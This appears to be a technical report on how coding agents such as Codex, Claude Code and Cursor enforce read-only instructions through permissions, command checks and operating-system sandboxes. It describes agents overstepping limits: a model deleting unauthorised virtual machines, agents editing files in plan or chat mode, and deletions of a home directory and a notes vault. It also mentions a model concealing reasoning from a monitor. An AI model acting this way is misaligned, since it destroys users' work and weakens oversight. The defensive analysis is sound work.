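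Severity level 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking and disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's interests, and OpenAI had never seen Sol do this.

Sol produced more level 3 behaviour than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. It suspected that Sol's greater persistence partly caused the increase, and found the effect could be stronger when the system prompt told the model to keep going. It also observed that such models tend to assume an action is allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously forbidden it.

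In one case from that real use, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

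The user had named the targets exactly, as UnderSpecBench would recommend, but that didn't prevent the mistake. Nobody had told Sol to leave the other machines alone, presumably because the user saw no need to. A prohibition such as "delete nothing else" might have prevented the mistake, but a permission limited to the three named machines would have done so regardless of what Sol concluded.

OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol. Astra still overreached sometimes, for example by using privileged access without clear approval or giving an automated process broader permissions than it needed.

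Astra probably does overreach less, but the evidence is not precise enough to support "half as often". OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and the company says that the simulation does not directly measure safety elsewhere. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI replies that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor. Astra also did better in the refusal tests, which measured what the model tried to do.

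OpenAI also compared Astra with Anthropic's models on tasks that involve operating computer programs, which it had selected to provoke misbehaviour. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports failure rates of 2.4% for Astra, 22.0% for Sol, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. All of them ran in a generic runtime without the usual protections of each company's product. OpenAI designed and ran the test for the launch of its own model, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The results are also weak evidence of how models behave in Claude Code, which has its own prompts and permission rules.

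### Small rates over many tasks

A failure rate that looks negligible for one task can matter a great deal over many. Suppose that a model breaks a read-only instruction in 0.1% of tasks, or one in a thousand. This is an invented figure for illustration, and none of the tests measured it. If each task is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

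If a model disobeys a read-only instruction in one of every 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tasks is about 10%. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance rises to 63%, because 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37. Ten developers who each give an agent 20 tasks a day would reach 1,000 tasks in a working week. To reduce their weekly chance of a failure to 1%, the model would have to fail only about once in 100,000 tasks.

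Real tasks are not independent. If a confusing project file or a long session causes the failures, they will cluster. For the same average rate, a given team is then more likely to get through the week without a failure, but teams that do have failures will have more of them. Many failures would be harmless, such as an edited comment that Git can restore.

Such reliability is also hard to show by testing. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. The locked-file test, which has the clearest prohibition of these tests, had 100 runs per model.

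## Turning a read-only instruction into a permission

When a user types "do not edit anything", the model receives the instruction, but the session's permissions don't change. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex edits files even "Chat" Mode*, a user reported that they had set the Codex extension for VS Code to "chat" rather than "agent" and told it not to edit files, but it edited them anyway. Another user replied that they had seen no documentation saying that chat mode wouldn't edit files.

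No major runtime appears to switch to a read-only mode on its own when given a read-only instruction. In Codex, the user has to choose read-only with the `/permissions` command or a launch option. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, asking Claude in chat to change the permission mode does not work.

Claude Code's auto mode comes closest to turning an instruction into a permission, since its classifier can enforce "don't push". But it usually can't enforce "do not edit", because Anthropic says Claude Code approves file edits in the working folder without consulting the classifier, apart from a few protected paths such as `.git`. Auto mode is now the default for new sessions in the terminal and VS Code, so many users have this limitation without having chosen the mode.

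Writing the boundary in the project's main CLAUDE.md file helps a little because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads this file from disk after compaction. The model therefore keeps the instruction, but the edits still bypass the classifier.

### The explicit switches

Codex's read-only mode lets the agent run shell commands, but the operating system blocks writes. Under the `on-request` approval policy, Codex can ask the user to approve an edit, while under `never` it can only read. OpenAI lists read-only mode with `never` for automated runs, but the combination also suits a user who wants no exceptions. Codex also recommends read-only mode when a folder has no version control, and it may start in that mode until the user marks the folder as trusted, but neither behavior is a response to anything the user typed.

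Codex also has a plan mode, which is easy to confuse with read-only mode. Vaughan (2026), in *Planning Mode in Practice*, explained that plan mode forbids changes only in the prompt and that no sandbox blocks them. For high-stakes work, Vaughan suggested creating a throwaway Git branch before planning. That protects committed files, but Git carries uncommitted edits over to the new branch, where the agent can still overwrite them. OpenAI gives better advice, which is to switch to read-only mode when planning without making changes.

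Claude Code's plan mode instructs the model not to edit files, and the runtime also blocks edits. *what is plan mode* (2025) quotes the instruction that Claude Code added to the model's input at the time, which forbade commits, configuration changes and all edits except to the plan file. The model can still use the shell. If auto mode is available, its classifier normally reviews shell commands during planning. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside its built-in read-only list. The classifier may be the weaker check, because by default it allows local file operations in the working folder. It might approve a command that rewrites a source file unless it takes plan mode into account.

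Approving the plan ends plan mode and starts the editing. The user can also leave plan mode with Shift+Tab, but when the approval prompt is open, those keys approve the plan, so a user trying to leave could easily start the edits by accident.

The `dontAsk` setting is closer to Codex's read-only mode. It refuses every action that would normally need approval but still allows file reads and read-only commands. The agent can still write if an existing allow rule or hook (a script the runtime calls before an action) approves the write.

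Cursor's Plan Mode has repeatedly failed to stop changes, as the forum cases showed. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt reported talking the agent into writing files during planning, and proposed that Cursor make everything except the plan files read-only at the system level. Someone replied that Plan Mode should now edit only Markdown files. That would protect source code from the edit tools, but it would not protect README or AGENTS.md, which are also Markdown files. The restriction also might not cover the shell.

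| Setting | Edit tools | Shell | What blocks a write | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex read-only | Restricted | Can read | Operating system | User changes the permission |
| Codex plan mode | Available | Available | Nothing beyond the session's usual permissions | User approves the plan |
| Claude Code plan mode | Blocked, except for the plan | Available after review | Runtime, with a classifier or prompt for commands | User approves the plan or changes mode |
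| Cursor Plan Mode | Markdown only | Available in reported cases | Runtime, for edits to other files | User approves the plan or changes mode |

The table assumes the user has not made Claude Code's bypass-permissions setting available. In Codex, an approved escalation can also let a single command write without ending read-only mode.

Gemini CLI's planning mode writes its plans to a temporary directory outside the project by default, according to Google's *plan mode*. Any other directory the user chooses must be inside the project, so that the setting can't let the agent overwrite files elsewhere. The mode also allows read-only MCP tools, for example to read a GitHub issue or a database's structure. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* promises research "with zero risk" in this mode, which is too strong if Gemini CLI relies on suppliers to say which of their tools are read-only.

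Cline, an open-source agent for code editors, has a toggle between Plan and Act, but the toggle alone doesn't show whether the runtime enforces the difference. A user can test any planning mode by asking the agent to create an empty file in a spare folder. If the model declines, the user still doesn't know whether the runtime would have blocked the write. To confirm that it does, the user needs to see the model attempt the write and the runtime reject it.

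### A rule for combining limits

A runtime could connect the instruction to the permission with a fairly simple rule. Current products implement parts of it:

1. Rank the permissions, with read-only as 0, workspace-write as 1 and full access as 2.
2. Find the highest rank that the administrator allows, the rank in the user's configuration, and the rank that the task's instruction implies. Where there is no limit, use 2.
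3. Apply the lowest of the three.
4. Store the result in the runtime, outside the conversation, so that compaction can't remove it. Give each subagent the same limit or a stricter one.
5. Loosen the task's limit only when the user does something explicit, such as choosing a mode from a menu. The administrator's limit and the configuration still apply.

In short, the permission in force is

min(administrator, configuration, task)

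Limits on particular folders can't all be ranked on a single scale, so the runtime can treat each limit as the set of places where writing is allowed. It then permits a write only if the target is in all three sets. If the configuration allows writing anywhere in the project and the task excludes `tests`, the agent can write anywhere in the project except `tests`.

Existing products often let one setting replace another instead of applying the stricter one. In Claude Code, a permission mode given as a launch option overrides one in a settings file. For example, launching it with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` overrides plan mode set in the project's settings. Deny rules work more like applying the stricter setting, because they apply in every mode.

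Codex has a similar complication with folders because, according to OpenAI, a rule for a specific path overrides a rule for the folder above it within a permission profile. If a user's profile makes `tests/fixtures` writable and the runtime adds a read-only rule for `tests` to the same profile for the task, the fixtures stay writable. The task's limit therefore has to be a separate check that a write must pass in addition to the profile's rules.

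Codex has a strict version of the administrator's limit. Once an organisation lists the profiles its users may select, Codex blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds later.

### Full access with a read-only task

Suppose the user in the payment example starts Codex with `--yolo`, which turns off the sandbox and approvals, and then makes the same read-only request. The administrator has set no limit (2), the configuration allows everything (2), and the instruction implies read-only (0). The runtime would apply the lowest value, 0, and run pytest in a read-only sandbox. If the user later wants the agent to fix the bug, they lift the task's limit and the session returns to full access.

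Codex doesn't turn a read-only instruction into a permission today. A `--yolo` session keeps its write access, so the files are protected only if the model follows the instruction. The user also can't create a profile with full access plus one restriction, because a custom profile can extend Codex's read-only or workspace profile but not `:danger-full-access`. The user has to switch to a narrower profile instead.

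In a Claude Code terminal session where bypass permissions have switched off plan mode's blocks, a deny rule would still block the edit tools, but the agent could change files through shell commands.

### Subagents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to subagents, which are separate agents with their own conversations. If a read-only limit applied only to the main agent, it would be easy to break by accident, because the main agent might ask a subagent to "fix the failing test" without repeating the user's restriction.

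According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex subagents inherit the session's sandbox policy. Codex also reapplies any choice the user made during the session, even if the subagent's own file differs. This keeps subagents read-only when the user has switched the session to read-only, but it can also remove a restriction. If a reviewer subagent is set to read-only in its file and the user started the session with `--yolo`, the reviewer gets full access too. Applying the stricter of the two settings would avoid this.

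Claude Code's auto mode likewise ignores the permission mode in a subagent's file. It checks each of the subagent's actions the same way it checks the main agent's, and the classifier also reviews the delegated task before the subagent starts.

In one of OpenAI's own examples, the instructions forbid edits that the permissions allow. The `browser_debugger` subagent is told "Do not edit application code" but has workspace-write access. It probably needs somewhere to save screenshots and logs, and a profile that allowed writing only to an output folder would provide that while keeping the application code read-only.

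### Who may lift a limit

Plugins, approval services and phone apps can answer permission prompts on the user's behalf. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that in several agents, a party trusted only to answer prompts could also weaken the user's rules. The paper also works out which changes a runtime can safely accept from such a party. Which changes are safe depends on whether the runtime records who wrote each rule.

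Let D(R) be the set of actions forbidden by the current rules R, and let R′ be the rules after a proposed change. If the runtime doesn't record authors, it can accept the change only if

D(R′) ⊇ D(R)

This means everything now forbidden must stay forbidden. If the runtime does record who wrote each rule, it can apply the same test separately to each author's rules, except those of the party asking for the change. That party can then remove its own restrictions but nobody else's.

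For example, a plugin might add a rule against editing `tests` and later ask to remove it. The user may have written the same rule. Without a record of who wrote each rule, the runtime can't distinguish the plugin's rule from the user's, so if it lets the plugin remove its own, it will also let the plugin remove the user's. Fei and colleagues proved that both limits are tight, meaning that a runtime with the same records can't safely accept more. In all 13 permission designs they examined, across ten systems, the limits correctly predicted whether the user's restrictions would survive.

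The runtime could label each rule with its author and let each party delete or replace only its own rules. This works for prohibitions but not for a list of permitted things, such as the network addresses an agent may contact, because an addition by any party widens access for everyone.

A task's read-only limit would therefore need a label showing that the user set it for this task. The runtime could then refuse a plugin's attempt to lift the limit and, when the task ended, remove it without deleting an identical permanent rule. Gemini CLI similarly labels the rules each extension adds and removes only those when the extension stops. In Claude Code, an administrator can put a restriction in the managed settings, where no answer to a prompt can change it.

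### Partial and unclear instructions

"Do not touch the tests" usually means the agent may read and run the tests but not change them. In Codex, a user can express this with a profile that makes the project writable and sets the `tests` folder to `read`. Setting the folder to `deny` would also block reading. The profile is harder to write if test files are scattered among the source code. OpenAI recommends exact paths or whole folders for read rules, because wildcard patterns such as `**/*_test.py` are less portable across operating systems.

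Some restrictions can't be expressed as file permissions. For example, "Don't change how refunds work" might rule out one edit to a file but allow another to the same file. The runtime can only pass such an instruction to the model, and perhaps have a person review the result.

Requests to "look" are harder to interpret. "Just look at the payment module" almost certainly means read-only, but "look into the failing test" could be a request to investigate or a polite request for a fix. When the wording is unclear, the runtime could start in read-only mode, show this on the screen, and let the user allow edits with a single key. "Don't edit yet" should work the same way, and only the user, not the model, should be able to lift the limit.

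### Errors in detecting the instruction

When a user gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "just look", a model will probably have to decide that it means read-only. The model can misunderstand the instruction, so this seems to bring back the problem that a read-only mode is meant to solve.

The runtime can allow this model, the detector, to tighten permissions but never to loosen them. If the detector misses an instruction, the session keeps the permission it would have had anyway. If it detects an instruction that isn't there, the agent can't write until the user intervenes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks contain a read-only instruction, and that the detector recognises 95 of them but wrongly restricts 2% of the other 900 tasks. The runtime would then enforce 95 instructions that it currently relies on the agent to follow, and would cause 18 unnecessary interruptions.

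If users come to rely on the detector and stop checking the mode, the five instructions it missed could be more dangerous than they are today. The runtime should therefore always display the permission in force. The detector should also read only what the user wrote, or a web page containing "do not edit anything" could stop the agent's work. Claude Code already leaves tool results out of its classifier requests for a similar reason.

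Interruptions also matter because a detector that often blocked ordinary work could push users towards full access. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping permissions, for people who find it impractical to approve every file write and command. Still, 18 interruptions in 1,000 tasks is far fewer than users would face if they had to approve every edit.

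Letting a model loosen permissions would be much riskier, since its mistakes could cause unwanted changes. Claude Code's classifier can do this to a limited extent, by clearing a block if the user says the action is allowed. But the user has to name the specific action, such as a force push to a particular branch, and the approval normally covers it only once.

### Choosing a restricted agent

The user can avoid the guesswork by choosing the permission explicitly. In Claude Code, putting `/plan` in front of a prompt starts plan mode for that request. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes attaching the permission to the agent itself, so that a user who wants a review picks an agent that can't edit. Each agent belongs to one of five tiers:

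| Tier | Purpose | Can write files | Has a shell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| readonly | Exploration and review | No | No |
| scribe | Documentation and similar work | Only in declared paths | No |
| operations | Git and deployment | Yes | Yes |
| specialist | Coding and analysis | Yes | Yes |
| orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Yes | Yes |

Removing the shell from the read-only tier blocks the most troublesome way for the agent to write to disk and avoids having to judge individual commands. But the agent also can't run tests or ordinary shell searches. In the payment example, it would have to explain the failure from the code alone, or ask the user to run the test and paste in the output.

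Madatha's software checks the tiers when somebody installs an agent. If a read-only agent's definition asks for a shell, the installation fails. In a test, the software rejected all 15 definitions that asked for tools their tier forbade, but Madatha had written those definitions to break the rules and says the result doesn't show how well the system works in real use.

After installation, enforcement depends on the runtime. Madatha says Claude Code rejects tools outside an agent's list, while an agent's definition in Codex provides little or no enforcement. That description of Codex looks incomplete, since OpenAI's documentation shows custom agents with a read-only sandbox setting.

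Few projects seem to use such settings. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub projects and found 31 that declared permissions, or about 0.5%. The method could have missed some, because each product has its own format for permissions. By comparison, 33% of the files for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, declared permissions.

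## Deciding whether a shell command will change files

Madatha's read-only agents have no shell, but most coding agents keep one because it is useful. In *FailureMem*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a bug-fixing system a shell for exploring code, and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 28.6% to 30.2%. Once an agent has a shell, the runtime has to work out from the text of a command whether running it would change files.

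### From text to a decision

The command check usually has four steps:

1. The runtime receives the command as a single string, such as `git diff payment.py && rm -r old_tests`.
2. It splits the string into separate commands at operators such as `&&`, which runs the second command if the first succeeds. Here that gives `git diff payment.py` and `rm -r old_tests`.
3. It compares each command with the allow and deny rules.
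4. It combines the results and returns allow, ask or deny.

The strictest result wins. If allow counts as 0, ask as 1 and deny as 2, the decision for a line of *n* commands is

max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Suppose the rules allow `git diff` and forbid `rm`. If a line runs `git diff` and then `rm`, the runtime splits it, checks each command separately, and refuses the whole line because it contains `rm`. Without the split, a rule that allows anything beginning with `git diff` would also allow the deletion.

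*Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026) describes this procedure for Codex, which splits only simple scripts. According to OpenAI, if a script contains a redirect, a wildcard, a variable assignment or control flow such as `if`, Codex treats the whole script as one call to `bash` and applies the rules to that call. A rule that allows `git diff` therefore doesn't allow `git diff > changes.txt`, which writes a file. Claude Code also checks the parts of a compound command separately (*Stop asking me*, 2026).

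A rule can cover a whole program or only some of its uses. One rule in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which show proposed changes on GitHub, without allowing the rest of the `gh` program. Allowing a whole program is much riskier. *Stop asking me* cites `gcloud`, Google's cloud tool, which can read logs but can also change a company's infrastructure.

Old approvals can also stay in force as rules. Anthropic says that if a Claude Code user answers "don't ask again" for a shell command, the approval applies permanently to that command in that project folder, while the same answer for a file edit lasts only until the session ends. A rule saved while fixing bugs in March could still apply when the user asks for a review in June. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reduces this risk by offering the option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would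 allow.

Products differ a lot in the rules they supply. Zhong and colleagues compared six agents in early 2026:

| Agent | Built-in rules for shell commands | How users write their own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | About 150 | Wildcards |
| Copilot in VS Code | 122 | Regular expressions, with no "ask" option |
| Codex | 120 | Command prefixes |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | Regular expressions |
| OpenCode | 10 | Wildcards |
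| Cursor | None | Wildcards, for allowing only |

The number of rules is a poor guide to how well they protect files. In 52 of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied, a filter checked the text of a command but failed to account for its effect. Sometimes the agent achieved a forbidden result with a different command, and sometimes a permitted command did something the rule's author had not expected.

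### Forbidden commands and permitted commands

If the author of the list forgets a command, a list of forbidden commands will let it run, while a list of permitted commands will lead to a refusal or a question.

Ma and colleagues built a shell that checks commands against a list of forbidden ones. Their system repairs bugs in web interfaces, and the agent uses the shell to look through the code before it writes a patch. The check rejects commands that delete, move, copy or create files, along with Git commands that change the project, network tools, package managers and `sudo`. It also blocks output redirects and command substitution, which inserts one command's output into another. If a line contains several commands separated by semicolons, the check compares each one with the list. It allows pipes if the receiving program isn't one that writes.

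This is a careful design for its purpose, but the paper's claim that the result is strictly read-only may not hold. The paper mentions running scripts to reproduce a bug, and a script can write files without using any command on the list. The protections it describes are checks on the command's text and limits on running time and output, though it calls the environment a sandbox. The paper reports how many bugs the system fixed but includes no test of whether the shell stayed read-only.

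Most lists of forbidden commands written by ordinary users are incomplete. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them failed to fully block the operations they targeted.

A list of permitted commands suits a read-only task better than a list of forbidden ones because reading code takes relatively few commands. Ma and colleagues name nine, including `cat`, `grep` and `find`, and consider this kind of access sufficient for exploring an unfamiliar project. Forgetting to permit a safe command only causes an unnecessary interruption, whereas forgetting to forbid a destructive one can result in a missing file.

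Deny rules are also useful alongside an allowlist. A team might allow most Git commands during ordinary work but forbid `git push` in every session. The deny rule still blocks pushes if somebody later adds a broader allow rule.

### A command that both reads and writes

A list of permitted commands can't rely on names alone. By default, the text tool `sed` doesn't change the file it reads, so `sed -n '1,40p' payment.py` only prints the first 40 lines. With the `-i` option, `sed` edits the file in place, so `sed -i 's/10/20/' payment.py` replaces the first "10" on each line with "20". A rule that allows `sed` permits both commands, and a rule that forbids it blocks a common way to read part of a file.

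Ma and colleagues allow `sed` but reject its `-i` option, which covers the ordinary case of editing a file in place. A stronger check would allow only the forms of `sed` known to be harmless and ask the user about any others, because rejecting `-i` doesn't block other options that might change files.

The same distinction matters when a user saves a rule. In a session that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. Codex proposed a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it with `sed -i` and searched for the new word. The user could approve the script and tell Codex to stop asking about `sed -i`. A rule based on that prefix would allow in-place edits to any file, although the user had asked to change only one.

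### The folder named with a tilde

A shell rewrites parts of a command before starting the program. It replaces a wildcard with the names of matching files, a variable with its value, and an unquoted tilde (`~`) with the path of the user's home directory. The program can therefore receive different arguments from those in the text the runtime checked.

Docker, which makes a sandbox for coding agents, describes a case reported on 28 November 2025 in issue 12637 of Claude Code's GitHub repository. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it by running `rm -rf ~` without quoting the tilde. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the home directory, so `rm` deleted the user's files instead of the folder. Zhong and colleagues include the same issue in their collection and also attribute the loss to the shell's expansion.

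Quotation marks would have prevented this. ShellCheck's *SC2088* explains that the shell doesn't expand a tilde inside quotes, so `rm -rf "~"` would have removed only the folder named `~`. The agent intended the right target but wrote a command that pointed to a different one, much like the agent that followed Windows junctions into a developer's live files.

A check can catch this mistake by expanding the tilde itself and recognising the home directory. That would also have caught a command Docker describes from the following month, in which Claude Code listed `~/` after three project folders it was deleting. Anthropic now says that an allow rule can't approve the removal of critical paths that Claude Code recognises.

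Variables and wildcards are harder to check because their meaning depends on the state of the machine when the command runs. The check has to reproduce the shell's behaviour exactly, and a file might appear or change after the check but before the command runs. Codex avoids some of this work by not interpreting lines that contain variables or wildcards.

### The script that deleted a vault

The command in the tilde case contained `rm`, but a Cursor user lost far more than they expected to a command with no reference to deletion or to the folder it deleted. The user kept notes in Obsidian, which stores them as ordinary files in a folder called a vault. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a post about a July 2026 version of Cursor, they described asking the agent to rename two GitHub repositories and package a starter version of the vault for release.

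The agent used `node`, which runs JavaScript programs, to start a packaging script. The command included the script's name, the source folder, a version number and an instruction to make a zip file, but no output folder, so the script used its default, the user's live vault. The script deleted everything in that folder, then copied in the starter files.

The agent tried to restore the vault from GitHub, but the user had deliberately kept personal notes out of Git. The restored folder looked right but lacked the daily notes, projects and tasks. Cursor suggested looking for older versions in Google Drive. It is unclear from the thread whether the user recovered anything.

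Cursor acknowledged that its deletion checks look for recognisable file operations and shell commands but don't inspect the logic inside a script. It advised users to treat scripts written by the agent as untrusted and to review them before running them.

The agent had written this script in an earlier session. A read-only mode started later would have stopped the agent from writing a new script, but the old one would still have been there to run. Most projects also contain build and test scripts that people wrote, many of which delete old output before creating new files.

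The runtime could read a script before running it, or ask a second model to do so. In this case, a careful reader could have found the delete instruction and traced the default folder to the vault. But scripts load libraries, start other programs and choose file names as they run. Alan Turing proved that no method can tell for every program whether it will stop, and it follows that no method can tell for every program whether it will delete a file.

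### ShellPlan

In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested eight production coding agents in November 2026 and found that the checkers in all eight allowed some commands that broke a read-only policy.

Li's proposed fix, ShellPlan, parses the command string once and, if the command is approved, runs the parsed result. In the usual design, the runtime parses the string to decide whether to approve it, then passes the string to a shell, which parses it again. If the two results differ, the runtime approves one command under the user's rules and the shell runs another.

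ShellPlan first translates the command into a typed plan, a structured record that keeps each program, its arguments and its redirects in separate fields. It supports only part of the shell's language. If a line uses anything else, ShellPlan does not run it automatically and escalates it instead.

It then checks the plan against descriptions of what each tool may do, which cover 20 common tools, including `cat`, `grep`, `sed` and Git's reading commands. The descriptions list acceptable options and arguments, so an unfamiliar option leads to an escalation. A read-only policy allows output to be redirected only to `/dev/null`, which discards it.

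Finally, ShellPlan starts each program directly, without a shell. It expands variables and wildcards itself, then checks the arguments again. For `sed`, it also turns on the tool's built-in restricted mode.

ShellPlan would have blocked both deletions above until somebody approved them, because it doesn't support the tilde and neither `rm` nor `node` is on its read-only list. But it could not have shown the Cursor user what was in the packaging script before they decided whether to approve it.

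### Results and costs

Li collected 4,174 commands that broke the read-only policy when run in an ordinary shell. ShellPlan admitted none of them. Li also had ten models carry out a mixture of attacks and ordinary programming tasks, with different checks in place:

| Check | Attacks that succeeded, out of 90 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 100 | Median delay per task with shell use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
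| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| A second language model | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

The delay is too short to notice. The loss of 19 ordinary tasks is serious, but it would be smaller in many real sessions. Nobody was available during the test to approve escalated commands, so each escalation counted as a refusal. Forty of the tasks were also written to use shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. On the other 60, agents completed 49 with ShellPlan and 53 without it.

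ShellPlan reduced task completion most for the four smaller or mid-tier models, which completed 18 of 40 tasks with it and 33 without it. The six stronger models completed 56 of 60 with ShellPlan, apparently because they were better at finding another way to write a command after a refusal.

Another drawback of ShellPlan is that it doesn't admit some steps that only read files. In 48 recorded sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software bugs, it admitted 343 of 456 such steps. In 12 recorded sessions from the agent OpenHands, it admitted none of 108. OpenHands began every command by changing folder with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support, so a user would have had to approve every step. Li suggests making ShellPlan keep track of the current folder, which would probably fix most of this problem.

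The perfect score against attacks also calls for some caution. Li designed both ShellPlan and the tests, and two rounds of review had already found and fixed 14 security faults in earlier versions. A third round found another fault, an unusual case that the final version handles wrongly. Even with no successes in 90 attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%.

### What the guarantee assumes

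Li proved that ShellPlan starts only the programs in the approved plan, apart from a few fixed checks of its own, and never passes any of the command's text to a shell. Li also proved, under two assumptions, a limit on which files an approved plan can write.

One assumption behind ShellPlan's guarantee is that the machine outside the project is trustworthy. The guarantee allows for an attacker who controls the project's files and any text the agent reads, but not one who controls the installed programs, the user's settings or the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits. If somebody has replaced `grep` with a malicious program of the same name, the guarantee fails.

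The other assumption is that each tool behaves as its description says. Li tested part of this by trying 1,213 options, and ShellPlan matched the tool for every one on whether the option takes the next word as its value. This makes the assumption more credible for the versions Li tested, but a new version could add an option or change an old one.

The second guarantee also has exceptions. `git status` and `git diff` may refresh Git's index, a file Git uses to track the project's contents. This happened in 5 of the 348 commands that ShellPlan admitted in the SWE-bench sessions. The guarantee does not cover reading private files.

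Most importantly, the limit on writes covers only the 20 tools with descriptions, which don't include test runners or build tools. When Li added pytest to the permitted programs, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted broke the policy against writing, all of them pytest runs. The agent in the payment example needs to run pytest.

### Where a command check helps

If a check recognises that a command will change files, it can refuse the command before any of it runs. If the operating system instead blocks a write halfway through a script, earlier steps may already have had effects, such as sending a message or starting another process.

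A checker can also explain why it refused a command. A useful message might be "`sed -i` edits files, and this session is read-only. Use `sed -n` to print lines." In Codex, a rule can include a justification for this purpose. The refusal tests suggested that a clear message may restrain the model better than a bare error. ShellPlan gives a reason for each refusal. It stopped at least one command in 54 ordinary runs, and the agents still completed the task in 36 of them.

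The check is therefore good at catching obvious mistakes and steering the agent towards read-only commands. It's a poor last defence because it has to classify a program before it runs. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns as guardrails against accidents and note that they can't contain a determined process once it is running. A sandbox can, because the operating system enforces its limits whatever the command does, as the University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code.

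## Blocking writes with an operating-system sandbox

A program changes files through the kernel, the core of the operating system. When pytest saves its cache, for example, it requests write access to a file, and the kernel either opens the file or returns an error. A sandbox attaches extra restrictions to a process, and the kernel applies them to each such request. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that Codex starts every sandboxed command with reduced permissions, which also limit every program the command starts.

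A read-only sandbox blocks writes regardless of the command's text, so it would have blocked each deletion by the packaging script that emptied the Cursor user's vault.

### macOS, Linux and Windows

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex prepares a Seatbelt profile, a list of what the process may do, to match the selected mode. It then runs the command under that profile with a program called `sandbox-exec`.

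On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the file system. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes how Codex sets this up:

1. It mounts the whole file system as read-only.
2. It mounts each folder that the session may write to again, this time as writable.
3. Inside those folders, it makes protected paths such as `.git` read-only again.

In read-only mode, step 2 adds no writable folders. The payment module appears at its usual path, but the kernel blocks writes to it as if it were on a read-only disc. The agent can't get around this with `chmod`, because changing a file's permissions is also a write.

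Codex adds a seccomp filter that restricts network access by blocking certain kinds of requests to the kernel. It also sets a flag that stops the command from gaining extra privileges, for example through `sudo`.

Older descriptions of Codex mention Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process limit its own access to files. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex as using Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. Landlock is still available as a fallback, but only for policies that fit Codex's older, simpler permission settings.

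Windows had no ready-made equivalent. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. The team considered three existing Windows features and rejected them all:

- AppContainer suits an app that knows in advance what it needs, whereas an agent may run any developer tool.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so the agent would not be working in the user's real project. Windows Home also doesn't include it.
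- Integrity labels would have opened the project to every low-trust process on the machine, not just to Codex.

The team instead used write-restricted tokens. A token records the identity a process runs under. Windows normally allows a write if the user's account has permission, but with a write-restricted token, at least one identity on an extra list must also have permission. Codex creates an identity called `sandbox-write`, puts it on that list, and gives it write access only to the workspace. A command can then change files in the workspace but not the user's other documents.

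The list also contains Everyone, a built-in identity that covers all users of the machine. If Everyone may write to a folder, writes to it therefore pass both checks. This is presumably why OpenAI's *Windows* warns that the sandbox can't fully protect such folders. Codex lists the ones it finds, and anyone relying on read-only mode should correct those folders' permissions first.

Codex has two versions of its Windows sandbox. The unelevated version needs no administrator rights, but its network block is weak because it relies on environment variables that direct programs to a dead address, and a program can ignore them. The elevated version, which OpenAI recommends, runs commands under separate Windows accounts and blocks network access with a firewall rule. An administrator has to approve its setup.

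### When the sandbox cannot start

If a sandbox can't start, the runtime can refuse the command or run it without protection. Codex generally refuses. OpenAI says that on macOS, Codex won't run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the selected policy. On Linux, if the user hasn't installed bubblewrap, Codex shows a warning and uses its own copy. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs, so its users may have to load an extra security profile.

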